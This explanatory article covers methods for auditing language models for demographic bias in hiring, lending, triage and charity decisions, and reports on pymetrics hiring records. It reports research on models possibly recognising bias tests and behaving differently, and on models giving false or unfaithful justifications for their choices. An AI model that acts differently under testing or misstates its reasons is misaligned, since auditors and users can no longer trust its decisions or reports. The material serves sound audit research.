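The division of money changed more. In transparent bundles that varied race or gender, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount every time. In disguised bundles, it did so in only 2% of the race comparisons and 28% of the gender comparisons. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an equal share of $2,500. Some of this increase may be noise, because the calculation ignores which group each model favoured, so random gaps can't cancel out. The cause of the hardship mattered more than race. Claimants whose hardship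 had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had brought it on themselves.

Lukk suggests that models may recognise a transparent bundle as a bias test and give the socially acceptable answer. As evidence, Lukk notes that the models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the reason for the need. But that reason is relevant to who should get the money, while a name is not. Equal shares may therefore be the right answer to equal claims, as Lukk also acknowledges. To separate these explanations, an audit would have to vary something irrelevant to the decision and unrelated to race or gender.

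### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* includes that comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran combined Lukk's 40 names with 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients. Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra answered 40,726 requests in total. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks, which Lukk had treated as invalid answers.

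The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three response formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). Chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual 5% level (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. If only one result were significant, its p-value would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 36 = 0.0014. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

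In the ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Either result would count as significant if it were the only test, and both are about half the size of the gap in Lukk's ratings, so a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings is still possible. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for white names, a difference that chance could explain.

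Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether Black applicants' results in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically spread around their average.) The interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this result alone is weak evidence either way.

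### When does "no difference" mean something?

An audit can find no difference because none exists or because the audit could not have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran used three checks to tell these two cases apart.

The researchers first added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis to see whether it would recover them. The sizes are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation here is about 1.1 rank positions.

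| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger planted gaps. It estimated the two smaller ones about right but could not distinguish them from zero, and Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is in that smaller range. Planting a gap in the rankings tests only the statistics, so it can't show whether the models detected what the names signal, which the researchers did not measure.

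The next check is the detection floor, the smallest difference that an audit could reliably have found. It depends on the standard error, which describes how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another:

detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. A true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, would be detected 80% of the time. For the first 150 disguised hiring bundles, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection was about 0.25 positions, nearly four times the penalty in question.

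The researchers then added 600 bundles, which reduced the standard error to 0.027. With the larger sample they could run the third check, an equivalence test. An ordinary test asks whether a gap differs from zero, while an equivalence test asks whether it is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. The limits were the gaps that Lukk had published: 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. A gap passes if its entire 90% interval lies within the limit. The end of the interval farthest from zero is:

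bound = size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error = 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 positions

The hiring rankings pass because their bound of 0.052 is below the threshold of 0.067. With only the first 150 bundles, the bound was 0.174, so they would have failed, even though the estimate was close to zero in both cases.

| Format | Domain | Detection floor | Gap in Lukk's audit | Can the study exclude a gap that large? |
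|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | Hiring | 0.064 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating (points) | Lending | 0.042 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Rating (points) | Triage | 0.026 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking (positions) | Hiring, 750 bundles | 0.074 | 0.067 | Yes |
| Ranking (positions) | Lending | 0.132 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking (positions) | Triage | 0.232 | 0.067 | No |

In triage, a ranking penalty twice as large as Lukk's would probably have gone undetected. The hiring result is somewhat reassuring for employers, but not for banks or hospitals that rank people with a model.

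Even for hiring, the exclusion is incomplete. The bound of 0.052 compares Black applicants with white ones, whereas Lukk's clear ranking penalty was against Asian claimants. The researchers also disclose that they added the extra bundles after seeing the first estimate. Because they allowed ties, their result does not rule out a reversal when a model must rank everyone without ties.

They also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian claimants again ranked lower (by 0.064 positions) and Black claimants were again rated higher (by 0.193 points), but both intervals included zero. This suggests that something in the charity appeals may produce the reversal, but it doesn't show what.

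The same audit can put a tight limit on bias in one kind of judgment and a much looser one on bias in another. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had 17 models assess patients who differed only in race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after a correction that covered the whole study. Six were significant under narrower corrections within a single model's results, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid offers for Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the researchers could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. For decisions to offer an opioid, they could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points. Many of the models also offered an opioid to nearly every white man,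 the comparison group, which left little room for higher offer rates in other groups.

### Who comes first in the list

A position effect is a change in judgement caused by where a candidate appears in a list or pair. In the disguised bundles, Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.18. This difference is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than race or gender, but its effect is at least about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

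If an audit always listed the white applicant first, a model with no racial preference would seem to favour white applicants by about 0.11 positions, more than the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants. Rotating the order removes this error from the group averages, but an individual candidate listed fourth is still at a disadvantage.

The effect can be much larger in other models. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked models questions about social stereotypes twice, reversing the order of the two answer options the second time. A model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when it was "poor people" and 0.84 when it was "rich people". An auditor who asked only once would have found a strong prejudice against one group or the other, depending on the order. Across question categories, Laya's answer changed with the order 22% to 33% of the time.

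Labels can bias a model's choices just as positions can. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that seemed to do best when the right résumé came first in the list. The first résumé had always been labeled "A", and shuffling the labels showed that the effect came largely from a preference for that letter. Auditors who rotate the candidates but always label the first one "A" can't tell whether the position or the label caused the result.

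People may be less sensitive to order than models are, at least in some tasks. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order in which a man and a woman appeared strongly affected judgements by two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the effect varied by profession. Order had no significant effect on human participants' judgements.

### Do models recognise a bias test?

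If a model can detect that it is being tested, it might behave better than it would in real use. To check whether models could detect this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked about the request's purpose. One version of the question was multiple choice, with options that included routine processing, a test of decision quality and a test of fairness. The other was open-ended, and the researchers counted answers that mentioned fairness or bias. The table shows how often the models described each kind of request as a fairness or bias test.

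| What the model had judged | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The fourth row is a placebo in which all the names come from the same race and gender. Models still chose "a test of fairness" 74% of the time when the question offered it, slightly more often than for the disguised bundles that did compare races. When the question was open-ended, they almost never gave that answer. The multiple-choice question had suggested the idea, and auditors who used only that question would have concluded that disguise hardly works.

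The models' answers to both questions show that they easily recognise the transparent bundles. But they responded in the same way when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They tied all the candidates in every bundle in the first two rows, and in no bundle in the third and fourth rows.

The models also treated candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby, where there was no protected group to be careful about. This undermines the argument that equal treatment in an obvious test must hide a preference. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and identical applications are a good reason to use them. Still, the ties do not prove that the models have no preference, since a model hiding one would give the same answer. Recognition of the test and identical content always occurred together in these bundles, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

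When the models saw one application at a time, none of their descriptions of the request mentioned a bias test. Many of the large name audits in hiring use this format, so it is less likely that the small gaps they found resulted from models recognising the test. This evidence is indirect, however, because a model's description of a request may not reflect everything that influenced its answer.

### Why one run is not enough

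A model may change its answer even when the application stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients, keeping each patient's description identical. Across all pairs of runs, the agent's decisions differed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

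An auditor who swaps a name and sees 8% of decisions change may therefore have found nothing but this background variation. The reverse mistake is also easy to make. Suppose a model advances an applicant with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. If the auditor runs each version once, the chance of two different decisions is:

chance of different decisions = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the first version give different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second do so with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the expression above leaves (q − p)².

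With *p* = 50% and *q* = 60%, the name changes the applicant's chances by ten percentage points. Two decisions differ 50% of the time when the name is swapped and 49% of the time, on average, when it is repeated, so a serious bias adds only one point. Counting changed decisions is therefore a poor way to find a consistent preference, even when the auditor knows how much the model varies on its own.

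It is better to count the changes in each direction, as McNemar's test does, because random changes go both ways equally often. But opposite biases can still cancel out across applicants, and only repeated runs of each version can reveal them.

Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words reduces variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. It removed all variation in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer and most of it in the fourth, but answers from a model they reached through a commercial service still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the variation in the main model (interval 18% to 64%). Vohra and Ravikiran also used the low-randomness setting, but they note that their equivalence bounds do not account for any variation that remained between runs.

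### Building an audit that can be trusted

An audit should use the response format that the employer will use, and preferably others too, because passing an audit that rates people one at a time doesn't show that a model is unbiased when it ranks them. Some format changes seem harmless. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software function instead of as text, they found no detectable change in the demographic gaps. Whether a model is allowed to reason may matter more. In two models, allowing reasoning reduced Black applicants' rating advantage in hiring from 0.075 points to 0.009, though the second estimate is imprecise.

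An audit also needs evidence that the model is judging the documents at all. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of their four models copied that number every time. A copied number can't differ by race, so the pilot could not have detected bias in those two models. The researchers removed the ratings before the main experiment.

The small race and gender effects in *Minimal But Conditional* are more convincing because the audit first confirmed that its models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. This check tests whether a model responds to the document's contents, so it complements planted gaps, which test the statistics. The audit also found a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, which might have looked like age bias. Most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés, and only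 a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual.

Using several names per group also helps researchers avoid mistaking a quirk of one name for a difference between groups. Gemma 3, one of the models in the pain study, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but most of that gap came from one of the two white men's names. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh.

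Even careful auditors can accidentally give one group worse applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested reworded rating instructions, a flaw in the schedule that matched names to résumés gave Black applicants weaker résumés. Black applicants scored 3.01 and white applicants 3.43, an apparent penalty of 0.42 points. The same résumés had scored 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instructions, a gap of 0.43, so the new wording had almost no effect. After the researchers reassigned the names so that every résumé appeared equally often with each group, Black applicants scored 3.23 and white applicants 3.17.

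An audit should be large enough to detect the smallest bias worth finding. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests in Arabic, specifies before any data collection that 100 pairs of prompts can detect an average difference as small as about 0.28 standard deviations, while the 40 pairs in a single subject area can detect only differences of about 0.45 or more. An auditor who divides the results by occupation or group therefore needs many more applications.

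Typical biases are small. The 52 that *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected averaged 3.4 percentage points, and for 17 of them the 95% interval still included zero. If swapping a name changes a model's yes-or-no answer in 10% of pairs, the smallest gap an audit of *n* pairs can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(0.10 ÷ *n*). An audit would therefore need about 680 pairs to detect a 3.4-point gap and about 7,800 to detect a 1-point gap.

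Such numbers are often affordable. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 responses from commercial services, although larger models and long reasoning cost more. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduced the number of requests by choosing the most informative texts during the audit. On a hate speech detector with a deliberately added bias, their method needed 144 requests to measure the bias to within 0.02 on their scale, while an ordinary sample balanced across groups needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. But the method compares a model's accuracy between groups, so it needs correct answers, such as people's recorded occupations. There is no such record of the score an applicant deserves.

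## Why is a judgement about a person harder to audit than a technical answer?

A programmer can run a model's code against a set of tests, and a computer can check every step of a model's proof if it is written in a formal language. Tests can miss errors, but anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. A rating of an applicant's leadership potential has no such check. Experts may disagree about it, evidence of whether it was right takes years to collect, and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

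Correspondence audits avoid this problem because two copies of an application that differ only in the name deserve the same score, whatever that score is. But such an audit can't show whether either score was right.

### Past ratings as an answer key

An employer could compare a model's ratings with those its managers gave in the past. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) found a serious problem with such ratings at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors at the chain had rated 29,809 management-track employees as low, medium or high on both current performance and future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. They were 13% less likely to be promoted, and the potential ratings explained up to half of that gap.

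Women went on to outperform men who had received the same potential ratings and were less likely to leave the company, so their lower ratings were not accurate. Supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings the following year. Performance ratings are partly subjective too, but women were also ahead in sales among the employees for whom the researchers had figures.

A model that perfectly reproduced these potential ratings would look accurate but underrate women. The ratings still had some value. Benson and colleagues estimated that ignoring both potential ratings and gender would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the later performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would close the gap and improve performance, though managers might respond by giving women lower ratings in advance.

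### Consistent ratings can still be wrong

Leadership potential is what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can observe directly and that people must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a measurement as the true value plus an error:

measurement = true value + error

Averaging many measurements gets close to the truth if the errors are random and average zero, but not if they depend on the group being measured. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, which both men and women exaggerate, but men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct the difference. Similarly, if a model scores everyone in a group too low, scoring an applicant from that group twenty times could produce a very stable average that is still too low.

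Reliability means that repeated measurements agree, and an auditor can test it without knowing the right answer. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100, then 96 the next year. Teachers rarely change that much, so the model was probably at fault.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use another such test for models that compare people two at a time. If a model prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Ana, no ranking can fit its choices. The coefficient of consistency counts these loops:

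consistency = 1 − (loops found ÷ largest possible number of loops)

Four applicants can produce at most two loops, so one loop gives a consistency of 0.5. But a model that always preferred the applicant whose name came first alphabetically would score a perfect 1. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect a consistently biased judge.

A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach describe a health-care model that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicted future costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

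Researchers often validate a model's judgements by showing that they correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) objects that this proves little when the human ratings may not be valid either. It compares three papers that had models rate the fluency of text summaries from the same collection. One paper wrote its own definition of fluency, one mixed the original definition with irrelevant material, and one gave no definition. Their rating scales also differed. Keeping a definition consistent will be even harder for a judgement about a person, such as "shows leadership potential".

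### Fair by which measure?

Suppose, for the moment, that an auditor does know who is qualified. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 30 in B. A screener selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups:

selected from A = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 + 10 = 50

selected from B = 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 24 + 14 = 38

The error rates are equal because qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, as do unqualified people. Yet the impact ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. This gap is not statistically significant with 100 people per group, but it would be with 1,000.

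The gap depends on two differences:

gap in selection rates = (0.5 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12

The gap in selection rates disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the screener selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make the screener useless. A more accurate screener makes the gap larger. A screener that made no mistakes would select 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, for an impact ratio of 0.6.

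Being selected also means something different in each group. Of the people selected, 40 out of 50 (80%) are qualified in A, but only 24 out of 38 (63%) in B. An employer who noticed this would have a reason to trust the screener's choices less for group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these quantities. In hiring terms, with *p* as the share of a group that is qualified and *v* as the share of those selected who are qualified:

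share of unqualified selected = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × share of qualified selected

For group B to have the same *v* as group A, 80%, its false positive rate must be (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.8 = 8.6%. The screener would have to select 6 of B's 70 unqualified applicants instead of 14, so the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal. The table compares three policies for group B. In each, the screener still selects 24 of B's 30 qualified applicants, and nothing changes for group A.

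| What is equal in both groups | Selected from B | Unqualified people selected from B | Share of B's selected who are qualified | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 38 | 14 of 70 (20%) | 63% | 0.76 |
| Share of selected who are qualified | 30 | 6 of 70 (9%) | 80% | 0.60 |
| Selection rates | 50 | 26 of 70 (37%) | 48% | 1.00 |

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had shown that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, no tool with equally accurate labels could also have had equal error rates.

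*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. It considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability in both groups, qualified people have the same average score in both, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The theorem applies equally to human judges, so it is no reason to prefer people to models.

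Auditors may agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a screener is fair. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that people should debate them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. A developer can't settle them in advance for a general-purpose model, because different uses and populations have different requirements, as *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) points out.

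The example also assumed that the auditor knew who was qualified. Suppose group B really has 50 qualified people, but past managers recognised only 30 of them. If the screener treats the other 20 like the applicants the managers considered unqualified, it selects 20% of them, or 4. Together with the 24 it selects from the recognised 30, that makes 28 of B's 50 qualified applicants, or 56%, compared with 80% in A. An auditor who relied on the managers' records would still calculate equal error rates for the two groups.

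### Testing for merit as well as names

A name-swapping audit needs no such records, but its result means little if the model barely responds to merit. To test whether the model does respond to merit, auditors need to include some candidates who are clearly better than others.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés with a known right answer. For each of 186 job descriptions, they generated a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then removed one to three of these or added one to three preferred ones. A candidate who has all of another candidate's qualifications, plus at least one more that is relevant to the job, should win. The researchers also made pairs with equal qualifications but different wording and different signals of race or gender, for which the model should decline to choose. The table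 shows how often five of the nine models gave the right answer for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better-qualified candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 often declined to choose between candidates, even when one was clearly better. With real, anonymised résumés from an online forum, it declined to choose between equals 98% of the time but picked the stronger candidate only 43% of the time. A test using only equal candidates would make it look about as impartial as GPT-5. Gemma identified better candidates but usually chose between equal candidates as well.

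GPT-5 did less well when the candidates differed by a single qualification, choosing correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. The method also works only when one candidate has every qualification the other has. It provides no right answer for the many real choices between, say, a better degree and more experience.

Roy and colleagues used the same approach to build the 210 résumés for their name audit. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote one résumé with all the required qualifications, seven with one to three of these removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added. To check the intended order, they showed pairs of résumés to 15 experts. The experts agreed with that order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements, even though the changes were highlighted.

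Four models judged the résumés in six response formats: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. For the first three formats, the table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average judgement moved in the right direction after three changes.

| Model | Three required qualifications removed: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three preferred qualifications added: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
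|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Scores from 0 to 100 tracked qualifications best. Part of that advantage comes from how the answers were measured, because any drop in the average score counted, however small, while a yes-or-no answer can't improve for a candidate who already qualifies. This explains the yes-or-no results for missing requirements less well. For one software engineering job, the average score MiniMax gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, yet the model shortlisted the candidate every time.

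The other formats had weaknesses too. With the checklist, the models reliably noticed added qualifications, but MiniMax detected only 26% of the missing ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. When choosing between two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first. In the hiring, lending and triage audit, the first option had the advantage instead, so auditors can't assume which position a model will favor.

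The name tests used 0-to-100 scores, the format most sensitive to merit. MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS showed no detectable differences between names, which is more convincing because the same models lowered their scores when qualifications were missing. Nemotron, the only model with significant differences between names, was also the least responsive to added qualifications.

Individual scores could still differ sharply. When a résumé lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The complete résumé had scored 85 under both names. Roy and colleagues selected such cases after the scoring, and others went in the opposite direction, so they are better evidence of instability than of caste bias. The résumés were also artificial, and nobody knows whether a higher score would predict better work.

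### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

An auditor could also ask the model to explain its decisions. The explanation sometimes reveals bias, as when a model reviewing a paper cited the author's Nigerian affiliation as a concern. But a model may be influenced by a cue that its explanation leaves out, so an explanation that mentions only qualifications doesn't show that only qualifications mattered.

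Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified and then justified choosing one with a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

Roy and colleagues compared decisions and justifications in a separate set of stress tests. In 93 cases, pressure unrelated to the candidate's qualifications reversed the model's decision, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem, such as listing a missing requirement as met or contradicting the decision. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases (0.4%). The justifications were therefore least reliable when irrelevant pressure had changed the decision, which is when an auditor would most need them.

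These checks compared the explanation with the résumé and the hiring rules, so they could not show whether it described how the model had reached its decision. Even if every stated fact is true, the model may have decided for other reasons. The explanation still gives an auditor claims to check, but to find out whether a name affected the decision, the auditor has to change the name and compare the decisions.

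### Can one model audit another?

People can't read every recommendation a model writes, so researchers often have a second model judge whether the text is biased. Comparisons of these judges with people have had mixed results. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a model's bias scores differed from a person's by about as much as two people's scores differed from each other. In *CoBia* (2025), one judge model barely agreed with human annotators (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance), although the annotators agreed moderately with each other (0.54).

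How often a judge model agrees with people seems to depend on the task. For *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people labelled 100 stories for signs of gender bias, such as how the story divided status between its characters. Two judge models matched the majority label 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the question. That may be enough to compare the average bias of two models, but the judges still get many individual texts wrong.

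Some mistakes also lean in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The judges decided whether each answer blamed one person, blamed the other or stayed neutral. The researchers then added typing errors and informal spelling and removed punctuation, changes that were not meant to alter the meaning. One answer said only that there was no information about a woman's stamina, which a judge should call neutral.

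With a realistic amount of all three kinds of noise, Gemma 4 changed 1.8% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 2.1%, Qwen3 6.3% and Llama 3.1 12.3%. Across the four judges, a neutral verdict was significantly more likely to become a biased one than the reverse, by a factor of 120 in the most extreme comparison. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand a whole answer to call it neutral, while a single readable fragment can make it seem biased. They counted any verdict that blamed one person as biased, without checking whether it matched a stereotype. Even so, an auditor who used such a judge on messy text could report bias that the text did not contain, or mistake a difference in spelling between two groups' texts for a difference in bias.

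Judging fairness is harder still when people disagree. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions about dividing goods that 150 people had answered. In one, the respondent is one of four pirates sharing a treasure and must say whether their own share is acceptable. The seven main models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would have matched about half. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4.

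Models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large, where people also agreed most with each other. In less clear cases, most models were stricter than people about what was fair. Training two of the models on the human answers did not solve this, and one of them improved mainly by repeating the most common answer. The study was about a person's own share of goods, so its percentages don't carry over to hiring or to detecting bias. But the same difficulty would arise if 60 out of 100 people considered a recommendation stereotyped and 40 did not, and a single verdict from a model would hide that split.

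A model can help an audit by picking out texts for people to read, especially if several people also rate a random sample that includes texts the model did not flag. Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing one unproven measure with another can create a false sense of security, since two tools that both treat arrests as crimes will tend to agree however misleading arrests are. Similarly, if two language models have learned the same mistaken idea of what a leader sounds like, using one to check the other's ratings will not reveal the mistake.

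## What have real hiring records and legal audits revealed?

An audit with invented applications shows how a model responds to a name, but not what happens to real applicants. To study that, researchers need employers' records, which are hard to get. One study obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The screening software scored how applicants played online games and was not a language model. Its results passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled all the jobs. When they looked at each job separately, about one in ten of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

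### Four million applications and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from December 2018 to December 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records covered about 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions in finance, manufacturing, warehousing and other industries.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 58% of applicants for a position scored above 0.5. The researchers treat the rest as rejected because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications,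 and recruiters were unlikely to be able to read them all. The researchers did not see the final hiring decisions.

The size of the gaps in these records is weak evidence about language models, which read text and can respond to the name of a college or a turn of phrase. The same method of analysis still applies, because any vendor that screens for many employers can pool its results. Language models also share the risk that one vendor's software will judge the same person repeatedly.

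### Why the total passes and single jobs fail

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3). The company's researchers had earlier reported that its overall results met the US standard. But US guidelines apply that standard to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position where enough applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, then corrected for the hundreds of tests.

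| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of 772 positions. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, five times the pooled gap between Black and white applicants. The 29-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because positions where chance widened the gap were more likely to be among the 82.

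An invented example shows how pooling hides such a gap. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 0.92 |

Job 1 clearly fails, but the larger job dilutes its gap until the total passes.

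Pooling results across jobs can reverse a gap if the groups tend to apply for different jobs. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for a job that is easier to get, and 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants for one that is harder to get. If four fifths of Black applicants apply for the easier one and four fifths of white applicants apply for the harder one, with the rest applying for the other job, the employer accepts 54% of Black applicants overall and only 48% of white applicants, although white applicants have the higher acceptance rate for each job.

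Sorting the pymetrics positions by occupation did not reveal most of the adverse impact. Computer and mathematical jobs had a combined ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, just above the threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

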